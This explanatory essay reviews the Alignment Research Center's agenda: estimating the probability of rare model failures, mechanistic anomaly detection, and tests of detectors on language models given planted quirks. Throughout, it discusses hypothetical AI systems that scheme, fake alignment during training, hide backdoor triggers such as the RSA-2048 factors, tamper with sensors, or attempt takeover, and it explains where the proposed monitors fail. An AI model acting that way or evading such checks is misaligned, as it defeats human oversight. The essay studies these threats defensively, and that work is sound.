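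Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass its researchers. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

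Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%, and said that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. He knew his figure might sound overconfident, but he refused to raise it just to be cautious, because the stakes are so high that even a small probability would have convinced him to stay. Unlike most forecasts, his estimate therefore makes no allowance for the chance that he misjudged the plan.

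Partial success could still be useful. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi thought the best case for the work was an intermediate goal, a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher expected this to be useful for something, just as completely reverse-engineering a network would be. ARC has also said that partial success in estimating the probability of rare failures could have practical benefits.

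Matolcsi thought that even this goal would probably require a solution to empirical regularities, at least if the framework had to explain a variety of networks. But he said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. *AlgZoo* contains four families of networks on which to try such a method, and ARC has published a detailed analysis of only one of them.

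## Estimating the probability of rare failures

ARC's first planned use for explanations is to predict failures that have not appeared in testing. *Low-probability estimation* means estimating the probability that a model's output would be catastrophic on an input drawn from a given distribution, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. Rare failures can become common when conditions change, as in Hilton's example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

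### Three conditions, each one in a million

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that needs three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs instead of about 10¹⁸. These figures are only orders of magnitude. A million runs produce one hit on average for a one-in-a-million condition, but 37% of the time they produce none, and the estimate for all three together is then 0. Measuring each probability to within about 10% takes around 100 hits, or 300 million runs for all three conditions, and the product is then accurate to within about 17%. Direct sampling would need more than 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy.

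The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always held together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. So the explanation has to include any important connection between the conditions, whether it comes from the model, the detector or the inputs.

### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. The models always output the token (a word or word fragment) with the highest score. The rare event was that a model output one particular token from a vocabulary of 48,262.

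The experiments used eight input distributions, each of which draws 21 to 34 tokens independently. One produces random hexadecimal characters and another produces English words. A third begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capital letters and punctuation.

To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At the lower end, a token comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so even the measured value is uncertain by about half. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, sampling would give an estimate of 0 more than 99% of the time for a token with a probability of one in ten million.

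Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws samples from a deliberately skewed distribution and reweights them to correct for the skew. Suppose the inputs that produce the target token make up a millionth of D, and the skewed distribution draws them 10% of the time. Each hit then gets a weight of 10⁻⁵. A thousand draws give about 100 hits, so the estimate is about 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or one in a million.

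The hard part is finding the right distribution to sample from. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) considers each position in the input separately, and makes a token more likely there if the gradient suggests that it would raise the target's score. It therefore can't represent combinations of tokens, such as the last two tokens having to match for the target to become likely. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can represent them because it takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from a method for finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safety training.

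The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on random inputs, fit a probability distribution to its activations, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. They don't search for inputs that produce the target. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as if it followed a bell curve.

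Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the method based on ARC's ideas, splits the activations just before the model's final matrix into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that the parts are independent. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large on one input in a thousand. Of 65,536 random inputs, about 65 have a large first part and about 65 have a large second part, but probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 produce the target, so the estimate is one in a million. Sorting the values first avoids going through all the pairs. QLD isn't fully mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that activations on unseen inputs resemble the sampled ones.

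Squared error would be a poor way to score these estimates, since confusing 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would cost almost nothing. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the score penalizes underestimates more. An estimate of 0 has no score. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. This makes comparison possible, but it makes every method look better than it would in practice, where the true probabilities would not be available.

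Both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD was barely better than predicting the same well-chosen probability for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The ranking was the same on the four input distributions that Wu and Hilton held out until they had finished developing the methods.

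QLD, the method inspired by heuristic explanations, performed worse than methods that search for failures, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in its summary of the result. Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's approach. But QLD is a very crude explanation because it assumes a single split between two parts of one layer. Its poor performance is better evidence against that assumption than against heuristic explanations in general.

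### Where searching fails

Searching for failures can't always work. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output. If a model computed SHA-256 and one particular output were catastrophic, importance sampling would find no failures and would estimate their probability as 0. Treating the output as random instead gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

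Searching can fail in less artificial cases too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searching often finds no input that produces the rarest targets. The same paper criticises QLD-style methods because uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Suppose two activations are usually 0, and each is +10 or −10, equally often, on one input in a thousand, but never on the same input. They are uncorrelated and never both +10, yet presuming independence gives a one-in-four-million chance that both are. The paper found that in language models this kind of error mostly makes estimates for rare events too high.

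The 2026 paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a score exceeds 3, for example, one could multiply the chance that it exceeds 1, the chance that it exceeds 2 given that it exceeds 1, and the chance that it exceeds 3 given that it exceeds 2. This resembles the three-condition example, but it doesn't assume independence, because each later probability is conditional on the score exceeding the previous threshold.

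### Rare events in random networks

ARC's approach did much better on random networks in May 2026. Wilson Wu (not Gabriel Wu, who ran the 2024 tests) and colleagues replaced the last activation function in their random MLPs with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the threshold's input exceeds 3. They estimated this probability by third-order cumulant propagation, which used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples.

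For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about one in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. Plain sampling with the same budget almost always returns 0, and about 1% of the time it gets a hit and overestimates the probability a hundredfold. Its relative error is about 1,000%, which is worse than always guessing 0, and it would need about six million samples to match cumulant propagation. Cumulant propagation beat every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, or about one in 57 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing 0.

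Two alternatives were hybrids. One used samples to measure the mean and variance of the threshold's input and assumed the input followed a bell curve. The other also measured the third-order cumulant, which describes how lopsided the distribution is. The second hybrid did better than the first, but cumulant propagation did better than both, so it evidently calculated the third-order cumulants more accurately than sampling did.

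A slight skew in a distribution affects the probability of rare events much more than it affects averages. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 0.135% of the time. Adding a slight skew (a third-order cumulant of 0.1) raises this to about 0.194%, an increase of 44%, but has almost no effect on the variable's average after a ReLU.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a mechanistic method can estimate the probability of events that sampling would miss. But the rare event in these networks is the far end of a smooth distribution, produced by adding up many small random contributions. A model that starts failing only in the year 2032 would do so because of a specific mechanism that training built, and networks with random weights don't contain mechanisms like that.

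### Training against the estimate

With a good estimate of a model's chance of failure, developers could also train the model to lower that estimate. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and add them to its training data. In ARC's plan, the search only needs to find a kind of situation in which the estimated chance of failure is relatively high, even if it finds no input that causes a failure.

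If a dangerous event never appears among the training examples, training provides no gradient for reducing its probability. An estimate calculated from the weights doesn't need an example, so training to lower that estimate could make the event less likely before it ever occurs. This is also why Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD, since lowering an importance-sampling estimate means training on the failures that the search found, which is essentially adversarial training.

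Neither group has trained a model to avoid a rare failure in this way. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on a mechanistic estimate of its average loss, but ordinary training did slightly better. Their explanation is that a mechanistic estimate has the same bias at each step, which gradient descent may exploit, whereas errors from random samples vary and partly cancel. Training a model to avoid rare failures could run the same risk.

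For example, suppose a model fails when two features are both present, each occurs on one input in a thousand, and they are independent. The estimator correctly gives a probability of one in a million. Training then changes the model so that each feature occurs on only one input in 10,000, but always together with the other. If the estimator doesn't account for this new correlation, its estimate falls to one in a hundred million, while the true probability has risen to one in 10,000. Matolcsi lists this kind of error among his worries. Under ARC's plan to update the explanation throughout training, the updates would have to capture such correlations as they form.

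Matolcsi also doubts that the search could find suitable distributions. The search would have to describe a complicated range of realistic situations and predict that the model might misbehave in them, without being able to give a single example. He still thinks that training on estimates is promising and that experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful.

### Triggers that nobody can produce

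To catch a model that only pretends to be aligned, Wu and Hilton suggest an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be very strict, because a model given so many different and strange inputs might do something by accident that would count as catastrophic under a looser definition.

A wide distribution of prompts can easily include some triggers. If the date in each prompt is drawn at random from a century, 1% of prompts are set in 2032. But Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's with a trigger that is much harder to include. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes, and today's computers are far from able to factorise it. A model could behave well until it sees the two primes, check them by multiplying, and then attempt a coup. The chance that a random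 1,024-bit number is a particular one of these primes is about one in 10³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of a coup attempt would be so small that training to reduce it would have no noticeable effect on the plan.

In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, another post in Matolcsi's series, an ARC researcher counts the problem of estimates getting "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections, but reports that Christiano still expects to solve it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* outlines a way forward that allows input distributions nobody can sample from. For example, "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is a well-defined distribution, but nobody can sample from it because the factors are unknown. A mechanistic estimator might still work out what the model does after it checks the factors and finds them correct, without knowing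 the factors itself.

This would solve the problem only if the process that chooses distributions picked the right one. It would have to find the condition that triggers the failure, perhaps by examining how the model checks for it. ARC treats this as a technical issue that looks easier than its main problems, but has not published a method for it.

### Whose probability?

Matolcsi's other objection is that the probability may not be well defined. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But if one extremely unkind prompt in ten also has the other two properties, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 2.5 million times higher. This correlation depends on what people write, so studying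 the model may not reveal it.

ARC replied that an estimate need only be as good as the information in the model's weights allows. If the weights reflect a connection between unkindness and untruth, the explanation should capture it, and otherwise it needn't. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but says that this standard rules out many practical uses, since a model's weights presumably contain no information about how often users will provoke it into misbehaving.

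He also never worked out what "knowledge" means here, though he tried while at ARC. It might mean the probabilities that a scheming model uses when it plans. He argues that extracting those is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and that estimating probabilities over a distribution of inputs doesn't seem to help. Knowledge might instead mean something that training has built into the weights less explicitly. To show how hard this would be to pin down, he asks how likely ChatGPT is to end a response of at least 100 words with "I want to kill you" when the prompt is ten random words. He thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because so many unlikely routes lead to that ending.

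By 2026, ARC had a more definite answer. One of its researchers wrote that the explanation should describe the model's structure in general, and that the estimator should compute for longer when a question needs a more precise answer. Anything that is purely a matter of computation should be explainable. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than playing a set of games would. Facts about the world would come from data, and ARC would learn whichever ones are needed to predict the model's loss, reasoning that these include everything gradient descent could have taught the model.

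This answer makes "as well as the model does" more precise, but it works better for deliberate failures than for accidental ones. A scheming model has to choose a signal using what it knows, so an estimate based on the same knowledge could reveal the plan. An accidental failure doesn't require such knowledge. A connection between rare kinds of prompt hardly affects the average loss, so the model and the explanation may both fail to learn it, and the estimate could then be millions of times too low.

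## Whether an explanation can certify what a concept refers to

Low-probability estimation needs a detector that recognises a catastrophe in a model's output. In the SmartVault, the output is camera footage, and such a detector would accept a thief's convincing fake. Even a perfect estimate of how often the footage will look bad would not count this theft. ARC's other planned use for explanations, *mechanistic anomaly detection* (MAD), addresses this case by flagging inputs on which the output looks normal but arises for a different reason than in training.

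### The usual reason for a diamond on camera

The Alignment Research Center set out the idea in 2022. It starts with training examples in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In the predictor's output for these examples, millions of pixels form a very specific pattern, a diamond that looks consistent across camera angles and from one moment to the next.

The next step is to explain this pattern from the predictor's weights and its inputs. Any good predictor learns to match reality, where diamonds stay put, so that fact doesn't tell us how this one works. One predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. Another might simulate light bouncing off atoms, with a diamond as one stable arrangement of them. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that diamonds persist in the second predictor, but a heuristic explanation π of their persistence might be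 that the arrangement of atoms hardly changes, so light reflects from it the same way in every frame.

Now the predictor receives a new plan and forecasts footage of a diamond. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but π doesn't account for it, because π assumes a stable arrangement of atoms and the arrangement wasn't stable. The frames match because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light the same way. If the robber rigs the camera instead, π fails because the light no longer comes from the vault.

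Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. The diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here someone made a huge disturbance and engineered it to end in the same arrangement. MAD should flag all of these plans. ARC suggests we could define not stealing the diamond as the diamond continuing to appear on camera for the usual reason.

MAD looks for strange processing rather than strange inputs, which are what ordinary anomaly detection looks for. MAD might therefore accept a vault with a new carpet but flag an input that looks ordinary. Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks. ARC wants to know how much of the gap between f on a new input and f's training average comes from the mechanisms that made f vary in training.

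### Penalising unusual reasons

ARC's proposed training rule combines this test with a catastrophe detector. For a model M and an input x, the penalty is

max{C(M(x)), A(x)}.

C is 1 if the output looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the output arises for an unusual reason and 0 otherwise. The rule takes the larger of the two, so the model avoids the penalty only if its output looks acceptable and arises in the usual way.

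| What happens | C | A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, as in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A robber takes it in full view of the cameras | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| A robber leaves a convincing fake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The diamond stays because of a new kind of defence | 0 | Possibly 1 | Possibly 1 |

The last row is a mistake, and much of the debate about MAD concerns how often it would happen.

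A could also run while the system is in use. When it flags an input, the operators could shut the system down and retrain it on that input. ARC acknowledges that this isn't always enough, since even a brief shutdown might be disastrous, and people might be unable to judge the input even after A has flagged it. As with training against an estimate, gradient descent might also exploit A's errors, here by finding an unusual mechanism that A misses.

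### How much the usual reason must cover

A trained predictor probably relies on many heuristics. It may also give tampering a tiny probability even if no training example contains it, so a full explanation of the diamond footage would include tampering. ARC therefore chooses a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in training, and calls any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour "plausibly good". A flags a new output if some plausibly good part fails to account for it.

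For example, suppose the diamond looks safe because of a locked door in 70% of cases, a guard in 29.95% and a fake in 0.05%, and ε is 0.1%. Every plausibly good part must then include the door and the guard, so outputs that arise from either will pass. One plausibly good part leaves out the fake, so A flags any output that depends on a fake, without anyone having to label the fake as bad.

The rule can also flag harmless cases. If 2,000 heuristics each accounted for 0.05% of the behaviour, A could leave out any one of them, so the rule would flag every output that depended on a single heuristic. ARC considers this manageable, because one could choose a smaller ε or ask the AI for plans that work for the same mixture of reasons as in training.

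A worse problem is that every input has some rare property, such as its date. Someone could split "the locked door keeps the diamond safe" into one argument for 3 March and another for every other day. Dropping the 3 March argument hardly affects the total, so A would flag everything on 3 March. Christiano hopes to prevent this through the structure of explanations. An argument that never uses the date should still apply on any date, and A might be allowed to drop only pieces of a single explanation that doesn't mention dates. Both remedies need a precise account of what counts as a piece of an explanation, which ARC did not have.

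### Finding a glider without knowing what it is

Christiano worked through a simpler case in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (paulfchristiano, 2022). The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further down and one to the right.

Christiano imagines scientists who know none of this but have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor detects whether its own cell is alive. In his illustrative numbers, each fires on 0.1% of steps, so by chance B should fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps. This happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it consists of.

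They train a generative model that reproduces the readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and then applies the rules. If we presume that cells are independent, the sensors are independent too, and we can't explain the extra coincidences. We can improve the estimate by accounting for gliders. A glider's five cells appear by chance at about 0.004% of positions, and the path ahead is probably clear because most cells soon die. Under the rules, the glider then makes A fire, and B fires 100 steps later. This raises the predicted rate of coincidences to about 0.004%, which is 40 times the first estimate but less than half of the observed rate.

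An algorithm classifies a new coincidence by checking whether the events that the argument relied on occurred, namely that the five cells appeared and the path was clear. One reader asked how scientists who don't know the rules could follow such an argument. Christiano replied that they know how their model works, and that their methods have to examine the inside of the model even if the scientists never do so themselves. "Glider" then refers to whatever in the model produces the regularity that made the scientists coin the word.

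This definition excludes several lookalikes. If one glider passes A and a different glider passes B, the argument doesn't apply. Some coincidences happen by chance, but chance doesn't contribute to the correlation between the sensors, so the scientists should ask for an explanation of the correlation. A pattern called an acorn might also occasionally trigger both sensors as it grows. If gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and the scientists require only 99.9%, an explanation that leaves out acorns is good enough, and A flags the acorn.

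### What a pass would certify

A pass would certify that an output arises by the mechanism that usually produced such outputs in training. This is much weaker than certifying that the model's concept of a diamond matches ours. MAD doesn't translate any part of the predictor into human terms, so it doesn't solve ontology identification. For instance, the owner couldn't use it to find out whether the diamond has a scratch. That question would need its own regularity and clean examples.

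MAD also relies on people to ensure that the usual mechanism is the intended one. If a thief had replaced the diamond before anyone collected the training data, π would describe a fake that stays where it is, and a pass would mean that the fake was safe. But people only need to confirm the mechanism in easy cases, as in the plan to train a reporter. MAD tries to learn more from the same examples by using the reason for the predictor's output as well as the output itself.

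Even with clean data, the usual cause and the human concept can differ. Christiano applies the test to strawberries, whose colour, shape, seeds and flavour go together. A laboratory imitation fails the test, and a strawberry that a robot picks in a field should pass. An atom-by-atom copy fails because its properties go together as a result of the copying machine rather than the usual history of strawberries. Christiano first thought this was a bug but later decided it was right, because if he asked an AI to move him somewhere, he wouldn't accept being killed and replaced at the destination by a perfect copy.

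The test also rejects fruit from a plant whose genome someone sequenced and then synthesised, though most people would probably call that fruit a strawberry. So MAD picks out the usual cause of our observations, which is often but not always what we mean by a word. When the concept is "the diamond is safe", a test that is too strict is less dangerous than one that is too lenient.

A commenter on Christiano's essay *Returning to ARC* (2026) raises a broader objection: the weights determine what a model computes, but not which differences matter to people. For example, an employee who departs from a manager's instructions may be negligent or may be using good judgement, depending on the manager's purpose and the effects on other people. MAD partly avoids this problem because people choose the regularity and the training examples, so nobody has to find human purposes in the weights. This works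 fairly well for a diamond, but less well for "did what the user wanted", because no set of cameras reliably records that and people would disagree about which examples are clean.

### Mechanisms that are hard to tell apart

A pass is also uninformative unless an efficient algorithm can tell the usual mechanism from the others. Christiano's best example of how this might fail involves the *Fermat test*, which checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random smaller number a and dividing aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For example, 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. But 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime.

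A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). They pass because of an arithmetical coincidence that has nothing to do with being nearly prime. Below a million, there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who knew only the test might well invent the concept "prime" to explain why numbers pass it.

A problem arises when an AI searches for a number that passes the test and has some other property. If the property is divisibility by 3, no prime above 3 qualifies, and the search will eventually return 561. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good-looking footage may end up with one that involves tampering if the task is hard to do honestly. The predictor might have no way to represent the difference between tampering and doing the task. One critic called this a lack of capability, since an AI can't deliberately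 use a method it doesn't know about. Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to know about the method, because it only has to generate plans until one passes.

Better tests than the Fermat test exist. For example, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 on division by 561, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 isn't prime. Because such tests exist, primality isn't a true counterexample, and in 2022 Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient algorithm could separate. However, mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they had a reliable one, which required discovering new facts about numbers. ARC would need an automatic method that finds the distinguishing test about as easily as gradient descent finds the mechanism.

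Christiano estimated a roughly 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If it is false, other approaches fail too, because no training signal could teach a reporter to recognise tampering if no efficient reporter could do so, and understanding the network would not help either. Developers would have to rely on some other feature of tampering. For instance, they might make the sensors so robust that nobody could fool them by accident, then argue that an AI that fools them on purpose must contain a recognisable sign of it.

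### Harmless novelty

When Mark Xu of ARC discussed MAD with Filan (2023), they treated the link between anomalies and bad behaviour as one of its core problems. An AI guarding a diamond might do something unprecedented because it is hiding a theft or because it has found a better lock. In Matolcsi's example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's nanobots down, and the diamond falls back into place. If there were no nanobots in training, it's hard to see why this would count as the usual reason the diamond appears safe but tampering would not.

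The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recognised from the start that if nobody tries to steal the diamond in training, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) may flag a clever defence as anomalous just as it would a rigged camera. One reader of ARC's post thought that in important cases we would typically want an AI to act for unusual reasons. Matolcsi suspects that even a slightly different drill could cause a false alarm, while his former colleagues expect that only more outlandish events would. He admits that nobody can settle this without an algorithm.

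ARC replies that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do better than people, for example by finding plans too complicated for anyone to follow that keep the diamond safe in the usual way. That would be useful, but the restriction rules out the unfamiliar solutions for which people might most want a powerful AI. ARC also argues that false alarms matter less if the goal is only to catch deception, because people can look more closely at whatever A flags. That depends on how many alarms there are and whether people can judge them. If A flagged 0.1% of a million decisions a day, people would have to review a thousand cases daily, and in the hardest ones the footage would show nothing wrong.

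The most ambitious reply uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, both readings look good because the diamond is there. The diamond's presence is the latest cause the two readings share, and ARC hopes to define "safe" as this common cause. A now flags a new input if it finds an explanation that accounts for the sensors' agreement in training and for each reading separately on the new input, but not for their agreement on the new input.

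Suppose a clever defence keeps the diamond safe. An explanation of either reading has to include this fact, and an explanation of why the readings agreed in training has to include that a safe diamond makes both readings good. Together these explain why the readings agree now, so the input passes. If a robber instead rigged both sensors, one argument can explain the camera's reading and another the plate's without explaining why they agree, so A flags the input.

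A *glider gun* is a pattern that emits gliders repeatedly, and simple MAD would probably flag those gliders because they arise in an unusual way. Using the latest common cause of the two sensors might let them pass too. But it isn't clear what a correlation means on a single input. ARC thinks it can make sense of this for cumulant propagation but doesn't know whether it can in general. The reply is promising because it uses a real difference between defence and tampering, but so far it is only a sketch.

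A related idea relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out half of a plan to protect the diamond, the cameras may all show that the diamond is gone. If it carries out half of a plan to rig the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. One could use the predictor to work out what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions, and reject any plan for which the predicted footage is inconsistent.

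Matolcsi likes the idea but sees several gaps. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, although he thinks a good search could handle that. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and half of a hiring plan might fail without leaving inconsistent footage. ARC could respond by removing parts of the explanation instead of actions, such as "the hired people will rig the second camera". But the explanation for an honest defence also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and nobody knows what footage to expect if that fact is removed.

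The most damaging objection is that this test would reject an honest plan when a robber attacks the cameras as well as the diamond. An honest AI would defend both, and if it did only half of the work, the robber would rig some of the cameras and not others. ARC accepts this weakness and has no solution. Matolcsi also notes that simpler experiments, such as adding noise to an AI's activations and looking for signs of tampering, don't need heuristic explanations.

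### A model that deceived throughout training

ARC hoped MAD would also catch deceptive alignment. In its example, people train a model to predict videos, but the model's real goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. During training, the model concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its answers vary with what it believes about the videos. Later it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, and its answers vary with its strategy. Both cases involve the same parts of the network, but the variation comes from a different source, and MAD might detect that difference.

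Matolcsi objects that a schemer is helpful in training and attacks later for the same reason, which is that both help it gain power in the long run. If we define the usual reason broadly enough to cover new situations, it may cover the attack as well, and if we define it narrowly, the false alarms return. He never understood why ARC believed there must be a suitable definition in between.

ARC's reply is stronger than this objection allows if π is detailed enough. A schemer that waits for an opportunity has to check whether one has come. In training it never finds one, and a full explanation of its good behaviour would include that fact. When an opportunity arrives, that part of π no longer holds, so A can flag the input even though the model's goal hasn't changed. The rarity of the trigger wouldn't matter either. If a model attacks when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, MAD doesn't have to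 anticipate that trigger, as low-probability estimation does, but only to react when somebody supplies it. The cryptographic backdoors discussed earlier would still defeat a defender who saw only the finished model, so π would have to come from a record of training.

But this works only if the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model gives financial advice that subtly favours an ally in one answer out of ten, and nobody notices in training. The bias is then part of the usual mechanism. One in ten is far larger than any sensible ε, so every plausibly good explanation includes the bias, and MAD passes it in use. That pass would be correct by MAD's definition but would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of honesty. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could assemble training data that is varied enough to be useful but contains no such misbehaviour. ARC's replies don't remove this difficulty, because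 MAD has no standard of good behaviour apart from the training examples.

### When the right answer has a formal definition

ARC often studied an easier problem called *safe distillation*. T is a trusted model that reasons slowly and at length. Developers train a faster model, U, to give the same answers, but worry that U may only be pretending to cooperate. An anomaly is defined here as any input on which U's answer differs from T's, so nobody has to define what counts as an unusual reason for an answer. The detector must run as fast as U, so it can't consult T. It might still succeed, since U has learned to solve the same problems and must contain much of the information needed to predict T's answers. According to Matolcsi, ARC considered solving this problem a prerequisite for MAD in general.

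Matolcsi doesn't see how T would help in practice. ARC's vague plan was to match parts of U's reasoning with parts of T's, but the two may have little in common. For example, U might be a neural network that plays chess, and T an exponentially long search through every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine which of U's activations would correspond to which parts of T's search. Matching a network that answers in a single pass with a model that writes out long chains of reasoning looks similarly hopeless to him, especially if either can use a search engine. He concludes that T clarifies the question but doesn't make it easier to answer.

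A reply by Christiano in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* suggests a way to avoid matching one model's thoughts with another's. An estimator that predicted a chess program's chance of winning would never output the word "trying". But if the program decided to play badly in certain positions, its estimate would fall there, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to victory. This approach needs a formal definition of winning and a good estimator. ARC can't do this yet, and expects a chess program's computation to be about as hard to explain as a language model's.

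Christiano would handle an attempted takeover similarly. He would ask the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated the incident. To catch a better-hidden takeover, he could ask what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated thoroughly at the most revealing moment. He thinks answering such questions would bring most of the benefit. In the SmartVault, the estimator could predict whether a jeweller who opened the vault would find a real diamond. That prediction would be much more informative than the footage, but a fake that could fool the jeweller would still pass. Christiano says such cases would require ARC to return to the philosophical work of referring to the causes of our observations as well as the observations themselves.

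### Where the idea stood in 2026

The Alignment Research Center once described mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as the most promising approach it knew for telling mechanisms apart. In 2022 it suggested small problems for testing detectors. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid with two cameras and a pressure plate, and the detector has to notice when rocks of the right colour and weight have replaced the diamond. In another, a language model writes that a character screams, and the detector has to tell whether the model treats the character as scared or excited. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests practical detectors on language models with planted quirks, but such detectors don't need a general theory of what a reason is.

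That theory is still missing. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of its agenda, Michael Winer wrote that nobody had turned MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. He couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold while ARC studied why models get a low loss. Winer thinks a working version would solve deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. The claim about deceptive alignment seems too strong unless the training examples are free of deception.

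Christiano still believes that explanations will help define training penalties in terms of the causes of what we observe. He says ARC hasn't developed this idea recently because finding any explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck. That order makes sense, since mechanistic anomaly detection can't start without an explanation. But even in the Game of Life, where the explanation is already available, Christiano wasn't sure his method would recognise a glider that came from a glider gun.

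## Anomaly detectors tested on language models

Since 2023, researchers have tested detectors for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) on language models. Most of these detectors measure a model's internal behaviour on trusted examples, then flag new inputs whose measurements look unusual. None builds a heuristic explanation. The experimenters create the abnormal behaviour on purpose, so they know which inputs a detector should flag.

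### Alice and Bob

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues made 96 "quirky" models by training each of eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, further on each of 12 sets of questions separately. The training data contained correct answers for Alice and plausible mistakes for Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 12 + 14 = 36. He also thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich.

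The detector works in four steps:

1. At each layer, train a *probe*, a linear classifier that reads the activations and outputs the log-odds that a statement is true. Use only easy questions with Alice's name.
2. Run the model on these questions and record the outputs of all the probes as a list of numbers.
3. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the lists.
4. For a new input with list x, calculate the *Mahalanobis distance*, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), and flag the input if the distance is large.

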